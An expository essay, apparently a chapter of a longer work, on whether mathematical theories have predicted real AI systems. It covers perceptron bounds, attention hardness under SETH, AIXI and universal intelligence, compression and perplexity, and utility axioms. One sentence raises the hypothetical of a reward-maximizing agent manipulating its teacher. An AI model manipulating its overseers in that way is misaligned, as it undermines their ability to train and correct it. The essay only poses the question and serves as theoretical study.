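# How well mathematical theories have predicted the behavior of real AI systems

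## What does it take for a theorem to predict an AI system?

Mathematical theories of artificial intelligence use explicit definitions and assumptions to derive how a system that learns or makes decisions will behave. Some describe what a perfectly rational decision-maker would do. Others describe training, the process that turns a neural network full of random numbers into one that can translate or play chess. A formalism is a framework of either kind, together with the results people have proved or calculated in it. Researchers built the first formalisms in the 1940s and 1950s, when there were few real systems to test them on. Now that there are many, we can check what each formalism led people to expect of real systems, whether they expected it before seeing the evidence, and whether they were right.

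### Networks and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by some of the parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The results go to the next layer, which does the same with its own parameters. The last layer's numbers are the output.

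Training means finding good values for the parameters. It needs a loss, a number measuring how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and a rule for reducing it. The usual rule is gradient descent. Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves a little way in the opposite direction:

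$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For example, if the loss is $(\theta-3)^2$, the single parameter $\theta$ starts at 0, and $\eta = 0.1$, then the first gradient is $-6$ and the first step moves $\theta$ to 0.6. The second step moves it to 1.08, and later steps gradually approach 3. Real training adjusts billions of parameters together, and the loss is much more complicated than a parabola.

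Engineers want a network to generalize, which means performing well on data it was not trained on. A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee this, because the network could have memorized them.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) breaks a deep learning system down into architecture, data, task and learning rule. Experimenters can record every parameter, gradient and loss value during training, so "nothing about the learning process is hidden." According to the paper, the difficulty is that these simple ingredients interact nonlinearly and in an enormous number of dimensions. Even someone who knows the update rule exactly can't work out from it what a network will be able to do after training on a trillion words.

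In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action and moves to a new state, sometimes receiving a reward, which is a number the learning algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken behavior. In chess, the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. For a language model learning to program, the state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward might be 1 if the finished program passes its tests. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Mathematicians usually define the ideal policy as the one with the highest expected total reward, but we can't infer from this definition whether training gives a real network such a policy.

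### The perceptron's hundred mistakes

A theorem's conclusion holds whenever its assumptions do. Using the theorem to predict a real system also requires a bridging assumption, usually unproven, that the system meets the theorem's assumptions closely enough for the conclusion to apply.

The oldest good example is the perceptron, one of the simplest learning machines, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. It holds a list of weights $w$, takes a list of numbers $x$ as input, and answers $+1$ if the sum of products $w \cdot x$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise. The weights start at zero and change only after a mistake, which means either a wrong answer or a $w \cdot x$ of exactly zero. After each mistake, the perceptron replaces $w$ with $w + yx$, where $y$ is the correct answer.

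Suppose no example is longer than $R$. Suppose also that some fixed list of weights $u$, of length 1, gets every example right with room to spare, so that $y(u \cdot x) \geq \gamma$ for all of them. The number $\gamma$ is the margin. Then the perceptron makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes, ever. Albert Novikoff published a short proof in 1962, and it is worth seeing because it shows exactly where each assumption does its work:

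- Each mistake adds at least $\gamma$ to $w \cdot u$, by the definition of the margin. After $k$ mistakes, $w \cdot u \geq k\gamma$.
- Each mistake adds at most $R^2$ to the squared length of $w$, because the new squared length is $|w|^2 + 2y(w \cdot x) + |x|^2$ and the middle term is never positive on a mistake. After $k$ mistakes, $|w| \leq \sqrt{k}\,R$.
- Since $u$ has length 1, $w \cdot u$ cannot exceed $|w|$. So $k\gamma \leq \sqrt{k}\,R$, which rearranges to $k \leq (R/\gamma)^2$.

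For $R = 1$ and a margin of 0.1, the limit is 100 mistakes. At the 100th mistake, $w \cdot u$ is at least 10 and $|w|$ is at most 10, which is just possible. At the 101st, $w \cdot u$ would have to be at least 10.1 and $|w|$ at most about 10.05, which is impossible because $w \cdot u$ cannot exceed $|w|$. The limit stays at 100 however many examples there are and however many numbers each one contains.

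This is a convergence theorem, a proof that a learning algorithm reaches a stated result under stated conditions. (It is unrelated to instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means are useful for many different final goals.) Mathematicians later proved convergence theorems for gradient descent and reinforcement learning, whose conditions are much harder to check.

Now suppose a hospital wants to sort X-rays with a perceptron. The theorem implies that the perceptron will make at most 100 mistakes only if some list of weights separates the sick from the healthy with a margin of 0.1. Mathematics alone can't establish that such a list exists for the hospital's X-rays. If one mislabeled X-ray makes separation impossible, the perceptron will keep making mistakes no matter how many times it goes through the X-rays.

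The obvious way to learn the margin is to find weights that separate the data, which means training a model first. Someone who trains the perceptron, measures the margin afterwards and finds that the count stayed under the limit has only explained a result they had already observed. To predict it in advance, they would have to estimate the margin some other way, perhaps from last year's X-rays, and write down the limit before the run.

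### Minsky and Papert

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book largely about what perceptrons cannot do. The best-known example is exclusive-or, where the output should be yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit outputs yes when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$. The two "yes" cases require $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. The two "no" cases require $b \leq 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \leq 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \leq 0$. These two results contradict each other, so no single unit can compute exclusive-or.

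The book's general results covered a larger machine, in which fixed detectors each look at some of an image's pixels and feed one trainable unit. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of black pixels is odd only if at least one detector looks at all the pixels. To tell whether a figure is connected, at least one detector must look at a number of pixels that grows without limit as the image grows. Applying these theorems to real perceptrons required almost no bridging assumption, because the perceptrons people were building were nearly identical to the machines in the proofs.

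Adding a layer lets a network compute exclusive-or. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew this, but they doubted that a network with several trainable layers could learn anything interesting, since nobody had a convergence theorem for it. They recorded "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and invited others to confirm or reject it.

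Minsky and Papert's guess about networks with more layers was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams trained networks with an inner layer by gradient descent, and the networks learned exclusive-or and small versions of the odd-or-even problem. Every large AI model since has had many layers. There is still no general guarantee that training one of them will succeed, so Minsky and Papert were right that the theorem was missing. But they were wrong to treat the lack of a proof as evidence that training would fail, and the theorems they proved in the same book did not support that guess.

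### How attention lost its lower bound

One could in principle check whether a dataset meets the perceptron theorem's conditions. Other theorems about AI assume unproved mathematical claims, which could turn out to be false.

Language models mostly use an operation called attention, in which each position in a text draws on information from the others. Position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, and every position $j$ has a key vector $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The output at $i$ is an average of the values, weighted by how well the keys match the query:

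$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

Computing attention directly requires comparing every query with every key. A text of a million words takes a trillion comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples the work. From 2023 on, several groups proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better on all inputs if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true.

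The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the hypothesis in his *Computational Complexity* blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). $k$-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with $k$ variables or their negations. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. SETH, the stronger version, was that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which $k$-SAT can't be solved in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps.

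The logic puzzle $k$-SAT is connected to attention through a problem called orthogonal vectors, which is to decide whether two lists of $N$ vectors of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, with no 1 in the same position. A $k$-SAT formula can be converted into this problem by splitting its variables into two halves. Each way of filling in one half becomes a vector with a 1 for every clause it leaves unsatisfied. In a three-clause example from *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026), one half-assignment gives (1, 0, 0) and the other gives (0, 1, 1). These vectors have no 1 in the same position, so together the two half-assignments satisfy every clause. For a formula with $n$ variables, each list has $2^{n/2}$ vectors, and checking all pairs takes about $2^n$ steps, the same as trying every assignment. A substantially faster method for orthogonal vectors would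 therefore give a faster method for $k$-SAT.

Attention can be used to solve the orthogonal vectors problem because its exponential weights favor the best match. If the queries are scaled up enough, one can tell from the output which inner product is largest, and after some recoding, use it to determine whether an orthogonal pair exists. A fast algorithm for attention would therefore give a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors, and in turn one for $k$-SAT, which would make SETH false.

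SETH turned out to be false in October 2026, for reasons unrelated to attention. OpenAI released an algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, that solves $k$-SAT for every fixed $k$ in roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, which is eventually smaller than $2^{cn}$ for any $c > 0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refuted the plain hypothesis. In September 2026, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues had proved the strongest of the attention bounds in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* and tabulated the earlier ones, all conditional on SETH. The earlier bounds include results by Duman Keles and colleagues, by Alman and Song, and by Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*.

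| Lower bound | Error that a fast algorithm cannot guarantee | Size of query and key entries | Problem the proof starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duman Keles and colleagues | smaller than any power of $1/n$ | large, growing with the vectors' length | orthogonal vectors |
| Alman and Song | $1/n^C$ for some constant $C$ | about $\sqrt{\log n}$ | approximate closest pair |
| Gupta and colleagues | a constant | a power of $n$ | maximum inner product |
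| Haverbeck and colleagues | anything below ½, for values between 0 and 1 | about $\sqrt{\log n}$ | approximate closest pair |

All four theorems are still true in the form "if SETH, then no fast attention", but in that form they no longer rule out fast attention. Fortnow warns, however, that the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false, which is why the last column matters. The reductions from orthogonal vectors to attention still hold. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) states the result of Duman Keles and colleagues directly under the hardness of orthogonal vectors, and the inner-product bounds carry over in the same way. So do the closest-pair bounds, because Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams showed in 2019 that either approximate closest pair and orthogonal vectors can both be solved substantially faster than by checking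 all pairs, or neither can. The orthogonal vectors conjecture remains open, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), because a fast method for orthogonal vectors would give fast $k$-SAT, but the converse is not known.

Chukhin proves the replacement only for one restricted kind of computation, circuits of constant depth with vectors that are not too short. Beyond that, the evidence is mostly that people have tried to disprove it and failed. That kind of evidence looks weaker after this autumn. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) counts several central hardness hypotheses that were refuted within weeks of one another, and refutes another, on which some of the hardness results for orthogonal vectors in moderate dimension had rested. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a two-year-old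 draft listing his reasons for believing three of the refuted hypotheses. The first was that many people had worked on the problem, and he added, "This is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting." The attention bounds are probably still right, but there is less reason to be sure of them than there was in September.

None of this made any language model faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the refutation's settings that its best algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

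The attention bounds had the same gap between the asymptotic limit and real systems from the start. They concern the worst possible input as texts grow without end, while engineers care about ordinary text at the lengths they use. As Haverbeck and colleagues note, the bounds before theirs did not rule out a linear-time algorithm with error below $n^{-100}$, which is exact for any practical purpose. Huang and Chen give a faster algorithm, but its advantage is also small at practical sizes. For vectors of fixed length $d$, its time grows as $n^{2-2/(\lfloor d/2\rfloor+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. That is nearly linear for $d = 2$ or 3. For $d = 64$, a common size in practice, the exponent is about 1.94. At a million words, the saving over $n^2$ is then a factor of 2.3, which the logarithmic factors would almost certainly cancel.

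### Four questions

These cases went right and wrong in different places, so "was the theory correct?" is too blunt a question. Four narrower ones do better:

1. Was it an advance prediction, derived before anyone made the relevant measurement?
2. Was it quantitative?
3. Did anyone test it on systems like those in use?
4. Would a rival theory have predicted something else?

Minsky and Papert's guess does fairly well on these questions, even though it was false and had no numbers. It came years before the evidence, and researchers who kept working on deeper networks expected the opposite. People eventually tested it on the networks that mattered and could find out that it was false. The perceptron's mistake limit is a theorem with an exact number, but it does worse on the last question. A run that ends after 30 mistakes fits a limit of 100, but it also fits almost any account on which perceptrons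 learn at all.

Simon and colleagues list seven requirements for the theory they hope to see. The "predictive" requirement is that claims be "supported by simple, repeatable empirical measurements", with every major development verified in experiment. The "mathematical" requirement is that the theory make unambiguous quantitative statements. Together, these two cover the second question and much of the third, but not timing. A formula derived this year for a curve plotted in 2020 would pass, provided others could reproduce the curve. That seems too lenient, because a formalism with a few free quantities can often match a known curve, and the match is then little evidence that it will predict the next one. The "predictive" requirement also doesn't mention rivals.

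They ask for more in one respect, which is that a theory be "humble", or explicit about where it stops applying. That would have helped readers of *Perceptrons*. They also observe that the most promising current work gives up rigorous worst-case bounds and aims to predict the average case accurately. The mistake limit and the attention bounds are both of the older, worst-case kind, which is a large part of why they can be true and still give an engineer so little idea of how a system will behave.

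## Did the mathematics of universal intelligence anticipate today's AI?

The perceptron's mistake limit holds only if some list of weights separates the examples with a margin. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed a prediction method that needs only the much weaker assumption that some computer program generates the data. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting, and by 2007 he and Shane Legg had turned the result into a definition of intelligence. Large language models came more than a decade later, so if they match the theory, it could count as an advance prediction.

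### Solomonoff's prior

Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for $k$ from 1 to 4, but then gives 58. People choose 10 because "double $k$" is a simpler rule. Solomonoff's prior makes this preference mathematically precise.

Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealized computer that can run any program, and call it the reference machine. Write its program by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that the output starts with a given string $x$ is

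$$M_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$. The coin produces any particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so every extra bit halves a program's weight. If "double $k$" took 20 bits and the longer formula took 50, the first would have $2^{30}$ times the weight of the second, or about a billion times. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is $M_U(x1)/M_U(x)$. A program that gives a wrong symbol drops out of the sum.

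The method comes with a limit on its errors. Call the true source of the data $\mu$, and let $K(\mu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The proof, which Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) give in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, is short:

- The source $\mu$ is one of the candidates in the prior, so the prior gives any data at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives them.
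- In logarithms, the prior therefore falls short of $\mu$ by at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ in total, however long the data go on.
- That total is the sum of the shortfalls at each step, and the expected shortfall at each step is at least as large as the squared error in the predicted probabilities.
- The expected squared errors, added up forever, therefore come to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the limit is about 693, so the errors must eventually become negligible. No computer can calculate $M_U$ exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever print $x$.

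### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

AIXI is Hutter's ideal reinforcement learning agent, and it combines Solomonoff's predictor with a planner. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and then receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Its last cycle is $m$. Hutter (2012) writes the rule on one line in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

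The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be running the agent's environment, and the last sum is the total weight of all programs that would produce a particular history in response to the agent's actions. The bracket is the reward from now until the end. The alternating sums and maxima cover every possible future, with the sums averaging over what the environment might send and the maxima selecting the best action at each step.

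Legg and Hutter began with an informal definition, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $V^\pi_\mu$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is that environment's complexity on the reference machine. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

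Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities 1, 2 and 3. Agent A does well in the first and agent B in the other two.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight if $K$ = 1, 2, 3 | Weight if $K$ = 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B scores 0.1 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.4375, so A is more intelligent. Another reference machine might reverse the order of the complexities. B would then score 0.70 and A 0.2625, although neither agent has changed.

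### Changing the reference machine

Legg and Hutter knew that $K$ depends on the machine but thought the dependence was mild. If one machine can imitate another with a $c$-bit program, switching machines adds at most $c$ bits to any complexity. This is harmless for pure prediction, because it adds only $c \ln 2$ to the limit on total error. In the intelligence measure, however, $c$ bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of $2^c$. In the example, the ranking reversed even though no complexity changed by more than two bits.

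In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike worked out how bad this can get. Their construction, published in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), starts with any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary Solomonoff mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it pays zero reward forever. Their new prior is

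$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

This prior still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is as legitimate as the original under the theory's rules. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 99% of the weight is on $\nu$. An agent that follows $\pi$ can never discover that $\nu$ is wrong, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions until the agent departs from $\pi$. If it departs, its expected reward is less than $\varepsilon$. AIXI with this prior therefore follows $\pi$ as long as the expected reward from doing so is more than $\varepsilon$.

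Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, so does AIXI, while tossing a coin would get half of them right. The altered machine can also be fairly ordinary in some respects. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it can run any program written for the original machine with at most seven extra bits.

AIXI built on one machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" and that it has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the machine.

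Hutter had made his main case for the framework three years before these results. He argued that AIXI was "completely and essentially uniquely defined", unlike frameworks that leave the user to choose a prior. The 2015 paper retracts most of that claim. His other arguments hold up better. He wrote that AIXI is a definition and that existing methods can be understood as approximations to it. He also argued that it turns vague questions into mathematical ones, such as whether a reward-maximizer would manipulate its teacher. Both papers still give AIXI a role as a "gold standard".

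Neither of the two possible repairs is finished. One adds extra exploration, which brings an agent's average performance close to the optimum over time on any machine, but the agent has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are probably very damaging or dangerous. The other allows only "natural" machines, which nobody has satisfactorily defined. Until someone does, the measure can't predict how a real system will rank, because a tester has to pick the machine and the ranking depends on that choice.

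### Small games and random programs

Running AIXI requires replacing both its sum over all programs and its exhaustive look-ahead. Veness and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average over a much smaller family of models, which predict each bit from the bits just before it. They replaced the look-ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures, and used 500 samples for each decision during learning.

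The agent faced nine small tasks without being given the rules. It played noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, and poker with a deck of three cards. The largest task was a version of Pacman in which the agent couldn't see the maze and received only 16 bits about nearby walls, ghosts and food. On every task it matched or beat the rival learning programs.

This was a real achievement, but AIXI's guarantees did not carry over to the agent. The error limit applies to a smaller family of models only if the family contains a good model of the environment, which is a bridging assumption. In Pacman, each cycle took 26 bits to record and the predictor used at most the last 96 bits, so the agent remembered fewer than four moves. It also planned only four moves ahead.

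Hutter was impressed enough to write in 2012 that a variant of this agent could feasibly learn hundreds of arcade games by trial and error. In 2015 a DeepMind team partly confirmed this, reporting that one learning algorithm had reached roughly the level of a professional games tester on 29 of 49 Atari games. The team included Legg, as well as Joel Veness and David Silver, who had both worked on the AIXI approximation. But their algorithm trained a neural network by gradient descent to estimate the value of each action, without using a mixture of programs or looking ahead.

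Legg and Veness also turned the intelligence measure into a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated environments the way Solomonoff's coin flips generate programs. Simple environments come up more often, so an unweighted average of the rewards estimates the weighted sum, with no need to calculate $K$. For the reference machine, they used a programming language with eight instructions and added a ninth that writes a random symbol. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond.

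In runs of 100,000 cycles, the six agents finished in the order Legg and Veness expected, with random choice at the bottom and the AIXI approximation at the top. The approximation lost its lead in shorter runs because it learned slowly. Small changes to the language didn't affect the results, but Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine and called it "one data point". They also described a related test from the same year, with environments built from random patterns, in which people did no better than a simple table-based learner. They suspected that such patterns suit algorithms better than people. If so, who looked intelligent depended on the choice of environments, much as in the example of A and B.

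The measure also ignores computing time. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) observed in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that two agents that act identically get the same score even if one would need infinitely longer to choose a move. They proposed drawing environments from games and adding the logarithm of each game's running time to the length of its program, a combination the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in the 1970s.

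Levin's combination is also the basis of a test for language models from October 2026, which Hernández-Orallo describes in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026). The model has to continue a sequence such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The rule here is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", which is short for anyone who knows geography and would be extremely long for a bare Turing machine. Hernández-Orallo therefore uses a language model as the reference machine. An item's difficulty is the smallest value of

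$$c(p \mid t) + \log_2 \tau$$

over all descriptions $p$ that yield the right continuation. The first term is the number of bits that the language model needs to encode the description given the visible terms $t$. The second depends on $\tau$, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in working out the answer. The test also rejects ambiguous items. For example, "a, b, b, c, c" could continue with c if the $n$th letter appears $n$ times, or with d if every letter after the first appears twice.

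Hernández-Orallo gave a first batch of items to twelve models. The rank correlation was −0.79 between difficulty and performance, and +0.76 between a model's measured ability and the capability index from Epoch, a research institute. The difficulties count as an advance prediction because the method can calculate them before any model has solved the items, but the prediction is not very risky, since almost any sensible measure of a rule's length would assign longer rules a higher difficulty. With only twelve models, a correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.9.

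The new test deals with the arbitrary choice of machine by building in human culture. This seems right for language models, but it abandons the original aim of a measure that does not depend on human beings.

### Is better compression more intelligence?

The link between prediction and compression is arguably the part of the theory that best anticipated language models. If a predictor gives the next symbol probability $p$, a coding program can store that symbol in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit for a probability of ½ and three bits for ⅛. The total over a text is, apart from units, the loss that language models are trained to reduce. A better predictor is therefore provably a better compressor, though the claim that it is also more intelligent is a bridging assumption.

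In 2006 Hutter launched a contest to compress part of Wikipedia, reasoning that compressing well is closely related to predicting well and ultimately to acting intelligently. He argued that the ultimate compressor should "understand" all human knowledge.

In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter and Veness, tested language models as compressors in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Although it was trained mainly on text, it also compressed image patches to 43.4%, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures leave out the model's parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes. Including them raises the Wikipedia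 figure to about 14,000%. Solomonoff's theory does include the length of the program. The total would be smaller relative to the original for a text as large as a training set, because a receiver could then rebuild the parameters by repeating the training, and they would not need to be sent.

A year later, in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues measured how well about 30 public language models compressed recent text, and compared this with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, programming and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits per character tended to score higher, and the relationship was close to a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95.

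That is strong evidence about neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and more training tends to improve such a model on both measures. The winners of Hutter's contest are a different kind of compressor, and they fit the line badly. By 2024 the best had compressed the same gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 11% of its size, including the decompression program. That is within three percentage points of Chinchilla, yet the program can't answer questions. Perhaps most of what we call understanding lies in those last few points, but then the claim that "better compression means more intelligence" needs a good deal of qualification.

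### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, based a proposal for AI policy on the compression view. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Labs would agree on limits based partly on this number, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

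OpenAI has tracked the measure since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has tested models on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news's *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It was about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

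Pachocki also expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Numerical predictions made in advance are rare in this field, but the outcome this one predicts is vague, since nearly any impressive new ability could count as transformative.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was more critical. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he finds three drawbacks to basing limits on loss (summarized by oaoage in *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning.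 Developers can change the number by altering the training setup or test format. And a cap on loss would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each lab also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not levels.

Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show the first drawback clearly:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
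|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four but comes third on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Neither result should occur if compression is the same thing as intelligence.

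The results still fit a narrower claim, Kaplan's view that loss predicts what a model can do straight after pretraining. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did not have the intensive reinforcement learning that turned o1 and o3 into reasoning models, and the one of the two with the lower loss scores higher.

The figures are also less of a problem for AIXI than for the slogan about compression, because AIXI needs a planner as well as a predictor, and the Legg-Hutter measure rewards successful action. In 2011, Legg and Veness found that the AIXI approximation scored higher when they let it search more without raising the limit on its predictor's size. Pachocki himself notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, does not lower the model's perplexity. Still, this is not a success for the theory, because a language model's written reasoning is only loosely like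 AIXI's search, and nobody could have used the theory to calculate that o1 would gain 15 points over GPT-4o.

### Did the theory guide the builders?

Some of the people who built today's systems knew this mathematics. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on it under Hutter and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained learning from unlabeled data in a 2023 lecture as an approximation to Kolmogorov's ideal compressor. He said this thinking went back to 2016, two years before the first GPT model.

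But next-word prediction has a separate and older history. In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated how predictable English is by having people guess the next letter, and by the 1970s engineers were using next-word models for speech recognition. The transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, came out of work on machine translation in 2017. Solomonoff's and Hutter's equations assume unlimited computing power, so they provide no reason to prefer transformers, gradient descent or any particular amount of data. Even Pachocki links to Shannon's 1948 source coding theorem when he equates compressors with predictors.

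Hutter's forecast of how AI would develop was mostly wrong. In 2012 he described an agent that starts with essentially no knowledge of the world and learns vision, language and movement from rewards given by a teacher. He expected progress to run from arcade games to virtual worlds and then to selected real-world problems. Language models instead learned first from a vast amount of human writing and then from rewards.

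Marcus Hutter's Wikipedia compression contest came much closer to anticipating today's AI. In 2006, few people expected a program to acquire broad knowledge by getting better at predicting the text of an encyclopedia, and he offered prize money based on that theory. The contest's rules limit memory and computing time and count the size of the decompressor, so they exclude the large neural networks that later showed he was largely right.

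## Do language models have the consistent preferences that utility theorems describe?

Hutter defined AIXI to maximize expected reward, whereas utility theorems derive maximizing from an agent's preferences. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximizing the average of some numerical score. Since about 2007, some AI safety researchers have used such results to predict how capable AI systems will behave, and experimenters can now test the prediction on language models.

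### The four axioms

The theorem is about lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 30% chance of a bicycle and otherwise nothing. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
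- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other one is worse.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of $u$.

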